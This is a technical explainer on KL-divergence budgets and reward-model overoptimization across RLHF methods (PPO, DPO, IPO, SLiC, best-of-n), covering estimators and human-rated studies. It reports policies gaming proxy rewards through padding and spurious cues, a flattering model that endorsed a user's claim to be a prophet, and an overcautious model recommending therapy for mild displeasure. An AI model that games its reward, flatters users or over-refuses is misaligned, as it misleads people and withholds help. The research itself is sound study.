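# KL budgets and overoptimization: how proxy scores and true quality diverge across alignment methods

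## What a KL budget is, and why more optimization can lower quality

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further so that people like its answers better. The best-known form of this further training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps: people compare answers, developers fit a scoring model to their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the score. The score only approximates people's judgment, and some answers score high even though people would not like them. Developers therefore also limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. They usually measure this movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A KL budget is the amount of KL divergence that a method is allowed to use or ends up using. Lambert (2026)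 writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that much RLHF research concerns how best to use this budget.

### From preference pairs to a proxy score

Researchers call a language model a policy because it assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to every possible answer y to a prompt x. The reference policy is a fixed copy of the model from before alignment training, and researchers measure all distances from it. It has usually had some supervised fine-tuning, which means training on examples of good answers.

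The raw material is a set of preference pairs. Each pair holds a prompt, two answers and a rater's choice between them. To get from choices to scores, most work assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden score r and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

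Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the percentage.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Developers train it to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs, so that chosen answers score above rejected ones. Its output is the proxy score, which stands in for true quality as measured by human raters or a judge that had no part in training. The two agree only roughly. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human comparisons of summaries, and it picked the summary the rater preferred in 71% of validation pairs. Some of the remaining 29% is presumably label noise, but some is error that an optimizer can exploit.

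### KL divergence on two answers

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%. After training, the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. The KL divergence is the average of log(policy probability / reference probability) over the policy's own samples:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Identical policies have a divergence of zero, and a policy that always answers A has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, which is the maximum in this example. The divergence can be much larger for real answers, which are hundreds of tokens long, because the log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

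KL is not symmetric, although researchers often call it a "distance". If we instead average over the reference policy's samples and invert the ratio, the KL between the same two policies is 0.511 nats. This is the forward KL. The version above is the reverse KL, and "KL" without an adjective means reverse KL from here on.

### The objective and its solution

Standard RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

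expected proxy score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where β is the penalty strength. A large β keeps the policy near the reference, and a small one leaves it free to chase the score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, where pure score-seeking would collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

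The problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Lambert derives the formula by first combining the objective's two terms, both averages over the policy's samples, into one average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns maximizing this average into minimizing the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. That quantity equals the KL divergence between π and the distribution in the formula, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is the one in the formula.

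The solution therefore reweights the reference policy by multiplying each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If A scores one point more than B in the two-answer example, β = 1 gives a 73 to 27 split with a KL of 0.11 nats, and β = 0.455 gives the 90 to 10 split with a KL of 0.368 nats. No other policy with the same KL or less has a higher expected proxy score. For a real model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute, so practical methods approximate the solution or avoid computing the sum.

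### Five methods

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score, so a larger n means more optimization. The language model's weights don't change, but the returned answers follow a different distribution, which has a KL divergence from the reference.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in classic RLHF. The current policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes better-than-expected answers more likely and worse-than-expected ones less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clip on these updates. Once the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one leaves the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, pushing it further out no longer improves the objective. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the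 "old" probability comes from the policy just before the update. The clip therefore limits the size of one step, but many small steps can still carry the policy far from the reference. To limit this total drift, developers subtract β × log(π/π_ref) from each answer's proxy score and have PPO maximize the result.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues turned the closed-form solution around to express the score through the policy: r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the intractable Z(x) cancels. What is left is a margin,

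m = β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

and DPO trains the language model on a fixed set of pairs to minimize −log σ(m). The quantity β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, and it takes over the role of the proxy score.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) addresses a weakness in DPO that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If raters always prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model fits only with an infinite gap in score. The optimal policy then gives B zero probability whatever the value of β, so the KL penalty no longer restrains it. Even when only 80% of raters prefer A, three labels will all favor A about half the time, so small samples are often unanimous. A separately trained reward model tends to underfit these extreme cases, which the researchers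 argue protects ordinary RLHF. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared one, (m − 1)² in the notation used here, so the loss rises again when the margin exceeds the target.

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the chosen answer leads the rejected one by a set amount. In Zhao and colleagues' original version, the lead is the difference in log-probability between the two answers, with no reference policy. A second term keeps the model near its starting point by rewarding it for keeping a target answer likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) instead applies the hinge to the margin above, as max(0, 1 − m). DPO, IPO and SLiC then differ only in the loss they apply to m. Results labelled "SLiC" can come from either version.

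### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

Goodhart's law is the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this effect carefully for reward models. It uses the word "overoptimization" for the result, in which more optimization past some point raises the proxy score but lowers true quality.

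Length makes a good illustration. Imagine a prompt with three possible answers. One is terse and leaves out a needed step, one is complete, and one is so padded that the reader cannot find the point. The reference policy produces them 70%, 29% and 1% of the time. Their true quality is 0, 2 and 0. In the training pairs the longer answer was usually the better one, so the reward model has learned to like length, and it scores them 0, 2 and 3. The closed-form solution then gives these policies:

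| Penalty strength β | KL (nats) | Share of padded answers | Expected proxy score | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1% | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 7% | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | 1.01 | 14% | 2.01 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 2.79 | 65% | 2.65 | 0.69 |

At first, the policy mostly replaces terse answers with complete ones, and both the proxy score and true quality rise. Once few terse answers remain, the policy can raise the proxy score further only by replacing complete answers with padded ones. The proxy score keeps rising, but true quality falls almost to its starting level.

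The numbers are invented, but the feature is real. In the summarization experiments of Zhao and colleagues, training raised the average summary from about 24 words to 38, and raters chose the longer summaries as the best of four in 73% of cases, so some extra length was evidently worth having. When the team trained directly on the human comparisons, without first ranking the model's own samples, length kept growing without leveling off. Flattery is another such feature. Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet after an April 2025 update. He notes that preference data that overweights supportive answers can reinforce flattery.

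Rafailov and colleagues (2024) describe two common explanations for overoptimization in RLHF, and the padded answer fits both. The first is that training leads the policy to answers that were rare or absent in the reward model's data, where its scores are unreliable. The second is that the reward model may have learned a false cue, such as length, that held within its data but fails outside it. Gao and colleagues work through a case with ordinary random error, in which the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for high noise, so true quality rises more slowly than the proxy (half as fast if quality and noise have equal variance), but it never falls. A decline like the one in the table requires another kind of error, for instance errors that concentrate among the highest-scoring answers.

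Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy can earn high proxy scores even on prompts it has never seen. Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a separate reward model, since DPO, IPO and SLiC show the same rise and fall in true quality.

### Other ways to measure the distance

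If the KL penalty lets a policy drift into padded answers, a different penalty might not. The candidates mostly come from one family, the f-divergences. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, and Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, both use the standard definition. Take any convex function f with f(1) = 0 that is strictly convex around 1, compute the ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for each answer, and average f(u) over the reference policy's samples. The training objective keeps its form, with the new divergence in the place of KL:

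expected proxy score − β × D_f(policy ‖ reference)

The choice of f determines which changes to the policy produce a large divergence. The table below shows the divergence for two changes on a prompt with two answers. In the first, the policy almost never gives an answer that the reference gave half the time. In the second, it raises an answer's probability from 1% to 50%.

| Divergence | f(u) | Abandoning: 50/50 becomes 99/1 | Promoting: 1/99 becomes 50/50 |
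|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Forward KL | −log u | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 0.96 | 24.25 |

Reverse KL gives only a fairly small penalty for abandoning answers, which is why Wang and colleagues connect it with a loss of variety. Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy drops any answer that the reference could give. Jensen–Shannon penalizes abandoning a common answer and making a rare one common equally (this f yields twice the usual value). Chi-squared penalizes making rare answers common very heavily, and a rare answer with an inflated score is what ruined the policy in the length example. The rows are not on a common scale, so the same β means a different strength of penalty under each divergence.

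That last point makes comparisons hard to interpret. Suppose a developer trains with the KL penalty at β = 0.25 and gets the true quality of 0.69 from the length example, then switches to another divergence and gets 1.5. The new penalty may have kept the policy closer to the reference. In that case, the developer could have done at least as well by keeping KL and raising β to 0.6, and the switch only moved the method to another point on the same curve of quality against distance. Or the new penalty may have produced a better mix of answers than the KL penalty can at the same distance, which would be a different curve. That would be a strong reason to replace the KL penalty, which most RLHF implementations still used in 2026. If the curve is the same, switching would matter only if the new penalty were easier to tune.

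## Measuring how far the policy has moved

Researchers cannot compute the KL divergence of a real language model exactly, because the average in its definition covers every possible answer. They estimate it by having the trained policy answer a set of prompts and comparing the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to those answers. Different ways of doing this can change the estimate for the same model by several nats, which shifts the method along the KL axis of a plot.

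### Whole answers and single tokens

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) writes the KL of a whole answer as the expected sum of its per-token divergences, over answers sampled from the policy. The code in *Lecture 10* of Lambert's RLHF Book course estimates this sum by adding up the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens under each model and subtracting one total from the other. Lambert notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model.

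The KL is a sum over tokens, so it grows with answer length. A policy that diverges from the reference by 0.02 nats per token has a KL of 1 nat for 50-token answers and 8 nats for 400-token answers. Summaries became longer in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, which would by itself raise the KL by 58% if the divergence per token stayed constant. Dividing by length removes this effect, but the resulting per-token figure is not directly comparable with a whole-answer KL.

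Length can also explain much of the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues sampled answers from DPO-trained models of three sizes and fitted a straight line relating each answer's length to its log-ratio. The fit was best for the smallest model, and better at small KL budgets than at large ones. Two models with the same KL may therefore have moved in quite different ways, one of them mostly toward longer answers.

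### Three estimators and a correction

Most software uses one of three estimators, which Schulman (2020) called k1, k2 and k3 in *Approximating KL Divergence*. Each uses the ratio r = π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) for an answer y sampled from the policy. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which the reference gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each, the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the true KL is 0.368 nats.

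| Estimator | Formula | Value for answer A | Value for answer B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log r | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.66 |
| k2 | ½ (log r)² | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.34 |
| k3 | r − 1 − log r | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.67 |

k1 is simply the log-ratio. It is unbiased, meaning that its average is the true KL, but single values can be negative. k2 is never negative and varies less, but its average is wrong. k3 adds r − 1 to k1. Over the policy's samples r averages 1, so the addition makes no difference on average, and because log r never exceeds r − 1, k3 cannot be negative.

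Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value would therefore take about 40,000 samples with k1 and 200 with k3. At a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations were almost the same (2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k2 and k3), and k2 had a bias of 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 looked strictly better than k2, and many RLHF libraries adopted k3.

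Aligned models are often several nats from their reference, and at that distance k3 can be a much worse estimator than k1. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) used DPO to train GPT-2, a small model, to write positive film reviews, then estimated its KL on 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats and k3 gave 6.28 ± 2.54. The larger spread in k3 came from rare negative reviews that were still likely under the reference. An answer that the policy gives a thousand times less often than the reference adds about −7 to k1 but 992 to k3. For some prompts the variance of k3 is unbounded, and numerical instability in computing r also lowered its average.

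Their alternative keeps the sampled answers but replaces the log-ratio at each position with the exact KL over all possible next tokens. This Rao–Blackwell estimator is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is no higher than that of k1. It gave 6.76 ± 0.11. The film-review test applied k3 to whole answers, where r is a product of token ratios and can become extreme. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the common practice of computing k3 for each token and adding up the results, which the test did not cover. In this experiment k1 was accurate to about 2%, which is enough for a chart's axis, so there is little reason to risk k3.

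The choice of KL estimator matters more during training. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with a k1-based gradient and 18 with a Rao–Blackwell gradient. The Rao–Blackwell group made up 76% of the models with the best reward for their KL.

### The best-of-n formula

Best-of-n changes no weights, so there is no trained model whose log-probabilities could go into an estimator. Most papers use a formula instead:

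KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy follows from the ranks of the answers. Let u be the share of reference answers that score no higher than a given answer. For answers from the reference policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has the density n·u^(n−1), which is also the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the reference policy. The KL is the average log of this ratio, log n + (n − 1) log u, over the selected answers. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

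| n | KL (nats) | d = √KL | Highest possible win rate on the proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 99.998% |

Gao and colleagues used the formula up to n = 60,000. The last column is n/(n + 1), a limit on how often best-of-n can beat a single answer from the reference. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives this limit and disproves the common belief that the KL formula is always exact.

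According to *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024), the formula is exact if no two answers share a score, the number of possible answers is infinite, and the distribution of scores is continuous and strictly increasing. A real model with a length limit has a finite number of possible answers, so for it the formula is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. At n = 2, the true KL is 0.13 nats and the formula gives 0.19. At n = 16, the true KL has nearly reached its maximum of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 and keeps rising with n.

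The bound is close when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With δ at one in a million, this limit is 0.0005 nats for n = 16 but 2 nats for n = 1,000. Once n is large compared with 1/ε, where ε is the reference probability of the top-scoring answer, the error grows roughly as log(nε). For short factual questions, this happens at small n. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B model, the bound was already loose at about n = 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", although the researchers picked their examples by hand.

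They propose a better estimate that uses the reference probability ε of the answer actually selected:

(1 − ε)ⁿ × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) × log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε]

For very rare answers this reduces to the old formula, and for answers that are almost certain to appear among the n draws it approaches log(1/ε). It never exceeds the old formula. Its average is conjectured to be at least the true KL, which is unproven but consistent with tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

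Published best-of-n curves that use the old formula can therefore overstate KL but not understate it. This cannot explain why PPO uses more KL than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because correcting the error could only widen the gap.

The KL formula depends on how answers are selected. If a developer keeps sampling answers until one passes a test, the KL is the negative logarithm of the share of the reference model's answers that pass, as OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes. If 1% pass, the KL is 4.6 nats.

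### Why β is not a budget

The penalty strength β sets how much is subtracted from the reward per nat of KL, but it doesn't cap the total KL. The optimal policy depends on the score divided by β, so the scale of the reward model matters as much as β. In the two-answer example with β held at 1, raising A's lead from 1 point to 2.2 points more than triples the KL. Training may also stop well before the policy reaches the optimum.

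Two programs with the same β and the same reward model can also penalize different things, depending on which KL estimator they differentiate. Training needs the gradient of the KL. The weights affect both which answers the policy samples and the log-ratio of each answer, but automatic differentiation of a sample estimate captures only the second effect. Tang and Munos showed that differentiating k1 therefore gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty adds only noise, whatever the value of β. Differentiating k3 pulls the policy toward the minimum of the forward KL. Differentiating k2 gives the right gradient, even though k2 is the only one of the three whose average is not the KL. This result holds only when the policy makes a single choice, because adding up per-token losses leaves out the effect of early tokens on later ones.

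Classic RLHF avoids the problem by subtracting k1 from the score instead of differentiating it. Shah and colleagues compared the options by training the open-weight models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems. Training was stable with k1 in the score, became unstable at several values of β with k1 in the loss, and collapsed with k3 in the score. The reinforcement learning method GRPO popularized putting k3 in the loss. Training was stable with this version despite its wrong gradient, but the versions with correct gradients produced better models. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2.

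Direct alignment methods have no KL term in their losses at all. The reference enters only through the margin m on the dataset's pairs. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, analyzed how such losses hold the policy back. They write ρ for the chosen answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, so m = βρ, and approximate any smooth loss f near the reference, where ρ is small:

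average loss ≈ f(0) + f′(0) β × average of ρ + ½ f″(0) β² × average of ρ²

Since f′(0) is negative, the second term rewards a larger gap between chosen and rejected answers. The third term penalizes large gaps in either direction and acts as the regularizer. The gradient of the KL also comes from a squared log-ratio, but one averaged over answers sampled from the current policy, while the offline regularizer covers only answers in the dataset.

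Suppose the reference gives the chosen answer 40%, the rejected answer 40% and a third answer, absent from the dataset, 20%. If training cuts the first two to 4% each, the third rises to 92%. The gap ρ and the offline penalty are still zero, but the KL is 1.22 nats. In practice, the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers usually both fall during training, according to *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024).

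Tang, Guo and colleagues measured the offline penalty and the KL while training summarization models. With a large β, the two rose together. The penalty went from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL from about 0.3 to 32 nats, so a small change in the penalty came with a change in the KL about ten times as large. With a small β, the penalty grew quickly and its link with the KL weakened.

The same β also regularizes some losses more strongly than others. Near the reference, the strength of the regularizer depends on the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is 1 for IPO's squared loss and ½ for DPO's logistic loss, so DPO needs about twice the β for the same regularization. Farther out, the overall shape of the loss matters more. The logistic loss, unlike the squared and hinge losses, keeps favoring a larger margin no matter how large the margin gets. An exponential loss has the same ratio as the squared loss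 but, like the logistic loss, always favors a larger margin, and in the experiments it produced about as much KL as the logistic loss.

The median KL during training barely differed between losses at small β, but at large β the squared loss had a lower KL than the logistic loss, with the hinge loss in between. Rafailov and colleagues also found that IPO generally reached a lower KL than DPO and SLiC at the same β, and that a 1-billion-parameter model ended much farther from its reference than larger models did under the same settings. β therefore can't be used to compare distances across losses or model sizes.

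### Forward KL as an axis

Rafailov and colleagues also measured distance without sampling from the policy. They averaged log(π/π_ref) over preferred answers in held-out data. Developers usually fine-tune the reference on preferred answers, so these answers resemble the reference's samples. The average is therefore roughly minus the forward KL. Win rates again rose and then fell when plotted against the square root of this KL estimate.

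A curve plotted against forward KL may have the same shape as one plotted against reverse KL, but its points will fall at different KL values. Forward KL penalizes promoting rare answers less than reverse KL does, so a policy that has adopted a rare, padded style will look closer to its reference under forward KL. The approximation also depends on the reference having been trained on similar preferred answers.

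The names for the two directions of KL also vary between papers. Tang and Munos call KL(reference ‖ policy) "reverse", while Shah and colleagues use that word for KL(policy ‖ reference).

### When the reference moves

Some methods update the reference during training. Gorbatovski and colleagues modified DPO and IPO to do this in two ways. A soft update blends some of the policy's weights into the reference at every step, and a hard update copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals, such as every 512 steps. The loss then restrains the policy only relative to a recent copy of itself, so the policy can end up far from its starting point.

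The distance plotted in a chart must still be measured from the original model, because the KL from the current reference is zero immediately after a hard update, however far the policy has moved. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore measured KL between the original fine-tuned model and the trained policies on the full test set of a public dialogue dataset.

### Errors that make charts incomparable

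An axis labeled d can be misread because papers define d differently. Gao and colleagues use it for the square root of the KL, whereas Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use it for the KL itself, computed over a fixed pool of items. Their upper limit of d = 0.10 would be 0.32 on the square-root scale. A best-of-16 point can help identify which scale a plot uses, because the best-of-n formula puts it at 1.84 on a KL axis and 1.35 on a square-root axis.

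It is harder to tell from a chart where the answers came from. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 estimates neither direction of KL unless the tokens come from the policy under test. It still gives a positive number, so the chart doesn't reveal the error. The k1 average may fall below zero, which is impossible for a true KL. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) shows a training run in which k1 fell far below zero as the policy drifted out of control.

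| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Averaging over tokens instead of adding them up | Values are a small fraction of a nat, and longer answers do not raise them |
| Confusing KL with its square root | Best-of-16 is at 1.35 on an axis labelled KL, or at 1.84 on one labelled √KL |
| Using k3 on whole answers far from the reference | The estimate jumps with each new set of samples and disagrees with k1 |
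| Using answers from an older policy or a dataset | k1 may average below zero by more than sampling noise, while k3 stays positive |
| Plotting forward KL as if it were reverse KL | The method section describes an average over dataset or reference answers |
| Measuring from an updated reference | The KL drops to zero at each hard update |
| Using the best-of-n formula on predictable prompts | The KL rises with n although the selected answers no longer change |
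| Treating equal β as equal distance | Measured KL differs between losses or model sizes with the same β |

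## Choosing who judges true quality, and what human raters have found

Charting overoptimization requires a judge of true quality as well as a measure of distance. Human raters are the obvious choice, since the proxy score stands in for their judgment. But every point on the curve requires its own batch of comparisons, so researchers often use another model as the judge. A few teams have paid for human ratings, and their results also help researchers decide how far to trust model judges.

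### Summaries that got worse as their scores rose

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes an early curve with human ratings. The OpenAI researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They fitted a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model to labelers' comparisons, then ran PPO against it with several values of β to get policies at a range of KL divergences. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the people who wrote the posts. The chart shows how often labelers preferred the policy's summaries and how often the reward model predicted they would.

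Light optimization improved the policies, but with more optimization the labelers' preference rate fell below the prediction. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences, so higher scores went with worse summaries, and choosing a policy by score alone would have selected one of the worst.

The paper includes samples from a policy 250 nats from its reference. One begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a password left saved on a work computer have almost the same wording, with three question marks in the middle and a misspelled plea for help at the end, but they still show roughly what each post is about.

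The plea for help may come from a false cue in the reward model. In a separate test of later reward models, the team added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher in 66% of cases, and a 6.7-billion-parameter model did so in about 25%. Roughly two-thirds of the training posts were about relationships, often from people who wanted advice, so many good summaries probably ended with a question.

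Stiennon and colleagues also list the KL of several policies. With the same reward model and starting point, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then to 0.05 raised the KL from 3.8 nats to 9.4 and then 19.0. A KL in the teens is not too much in itself. The final policies, which used newer reward models, ended 18 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14 nats (6.7 billion) from their references, and people still liked their summaries. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones in 61% of comparisons, while they preferred those of a supervised model ten times its size in 43%.

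Where quality peaks depends heavily on the proxy. The team used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, to optimize three reward models and also ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower preference rate. The paper also reports, without showing the data, that labelers found best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good at the same average reward, but that PPO had the higher KL. If this is right, the two methods have different curves of human-rated quality against KL, even with the same proxy.

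### Chat and question answering

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained chat models of up to 52 billion parameters at Anthropic. The proxy score rose roughly linearly with √KL for much of training. Their explanation is that a small change to the policy changes the expected score in proportion to its size, but changes the KL in proportion to its square, because the KL is at its minimum at the starting point. The score therefore grows with √KL as long as the policy stays fairly close to the reference. This relationship helps predict the proxy score, but it doesn't show whether people agree with that score.

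Crowdworkers chatted with snapshots of the model from different stages of training and chose between pairs of replies. Their choices gave each snapshot an Elo rating. On this scale, which comes from chess, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. The ratings rose considerably during training, but less than the reward model had predicted.

Much of that shortfall arose because the predictions and the human ratings were based on different kinds of conversations. The predictions came from held-out prompts, for which the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had begun. In the crowdworkers' chats, the snapshots under test had also written all the earlier replies. When the researchers ran the reward model on the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. The rest may come from errors in the reward model, or from adding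 score differences that are not additive. For example, if B beats A and C beats B by two points each, C may beat A by less than four. A gap between predicted and human-rated quality is therefore not always due to overoptimization.

Some of it was, though. Earlier policies from the same project responded to almost any sensitive topic with the same exaggerated reply, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness while underoptimizing for helpfulness. The policy's harmlessness scores were at the top of the range covered by the reward model's training data, where there were few examples, while its helpfulness scores were well inside the range. The same KL budget can therefore be too large for one kind of quality and too small for another, which can't be seen from a single average rating.

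Best-of-n has done well with human raters at moderate n. Bai and colleagues tested n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the higher values. (The paper gives the KL divergence of best-of-64 as 4.2 nats, which is log 64, but the full formula gives 3.2.) *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) studied a version of GPT-3 that answers questions using a web browser. People preferred the model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time. A policy trained with PPO against the same reward model beat the same baseline only 58% of the time.

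Best-of-64 can win up to 98.5% of comparisons when judged by its own proxy, so a 68% human win rate looks low. Reward model error must explain some of the difference, but raters also disagree about close answers, which pulls any human win rate toward 50%. Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why PPO did worse. Best-of-n can visit many more websites before settling on an answer. The reward model may also have been easier for PPO to exploit because its training data came mainly from imitation and best-of-n policies.

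*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) also found a decline in human-rated quality, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Crowdworkers compared pairs of the model's answers to 10,000 instructions, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. The team then optimized against the reward model with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n answers. Crowdworkers compared the resulting answers with those from Davinci003, an OpenAI model. Their preference for the optimized answers first rose with the proxy score and then fell. The paper plots this preference against the proxy score rather than KL, so the result confirms that human-rated quality eventually falls but doesn't show at what KL budget this happens.

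### Forecasting the start of the curve

Choi and colleagues tried to predict the curve before any optimization takes place. Their method, PACE, needs a set of texts that several people have rated. One rater's scores, or those of an outside model, serve as the proxy, and the average of the remaining human ratings serves as true quality. No model is trained. The researchers instead reweight the texts so that those with high proxy scores count for more, using the same exponential weights as in the solution to the RLHF objective. They then calculate how much the average human rating rises at each KL. The forecast of this gain has two terms:

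gain ≈ A × √KL + B × KL

A measures how closely the proxy follows the human ratings, and B corrects for the bend in the curve. Both come from a formula that holds only at small KL. The team estimated them on a random 30% of the texts, used them to predict the gain on the other 70%, and repeated this with 50 random splits for each combination of proxy and human target. They checked the predictions mainly up to a KL of 0.10 nats. The table shows the average error at that KL, in each dataset's rating units.

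| Texts | Proxy | Actual gain | Error of PACE | Error with A only | Error from rater reliability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | One human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| SummEval (summaries) | GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| WMT (translations) | One human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| OpenMEVA (stories) | One human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

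PACE's errors are between 4% and 17% of the actual gain. The last column is for a forecast that uses only the spread of the proxy scores and of the human ratings, not how the two are related. With GPT-4o as the proxy, this forecast's error is more than twice the actual gain, so consistent ratings do not show that a proxy is worth optimizing.

The formula matters less than the ratings. Isotonic regression, a standard way to fit a curve that never falls, was about as accurate as PACE and slightly better on WMT. Good ratings matter most for the B term. Adding random noise of one standard deviation to expert ratings, or half a standard deviation to crowdworkers' ratings, eliminated the term's advantage. The calibration and test texts could share prompts and come from the same systems, so the results do not cover new prompts or models.

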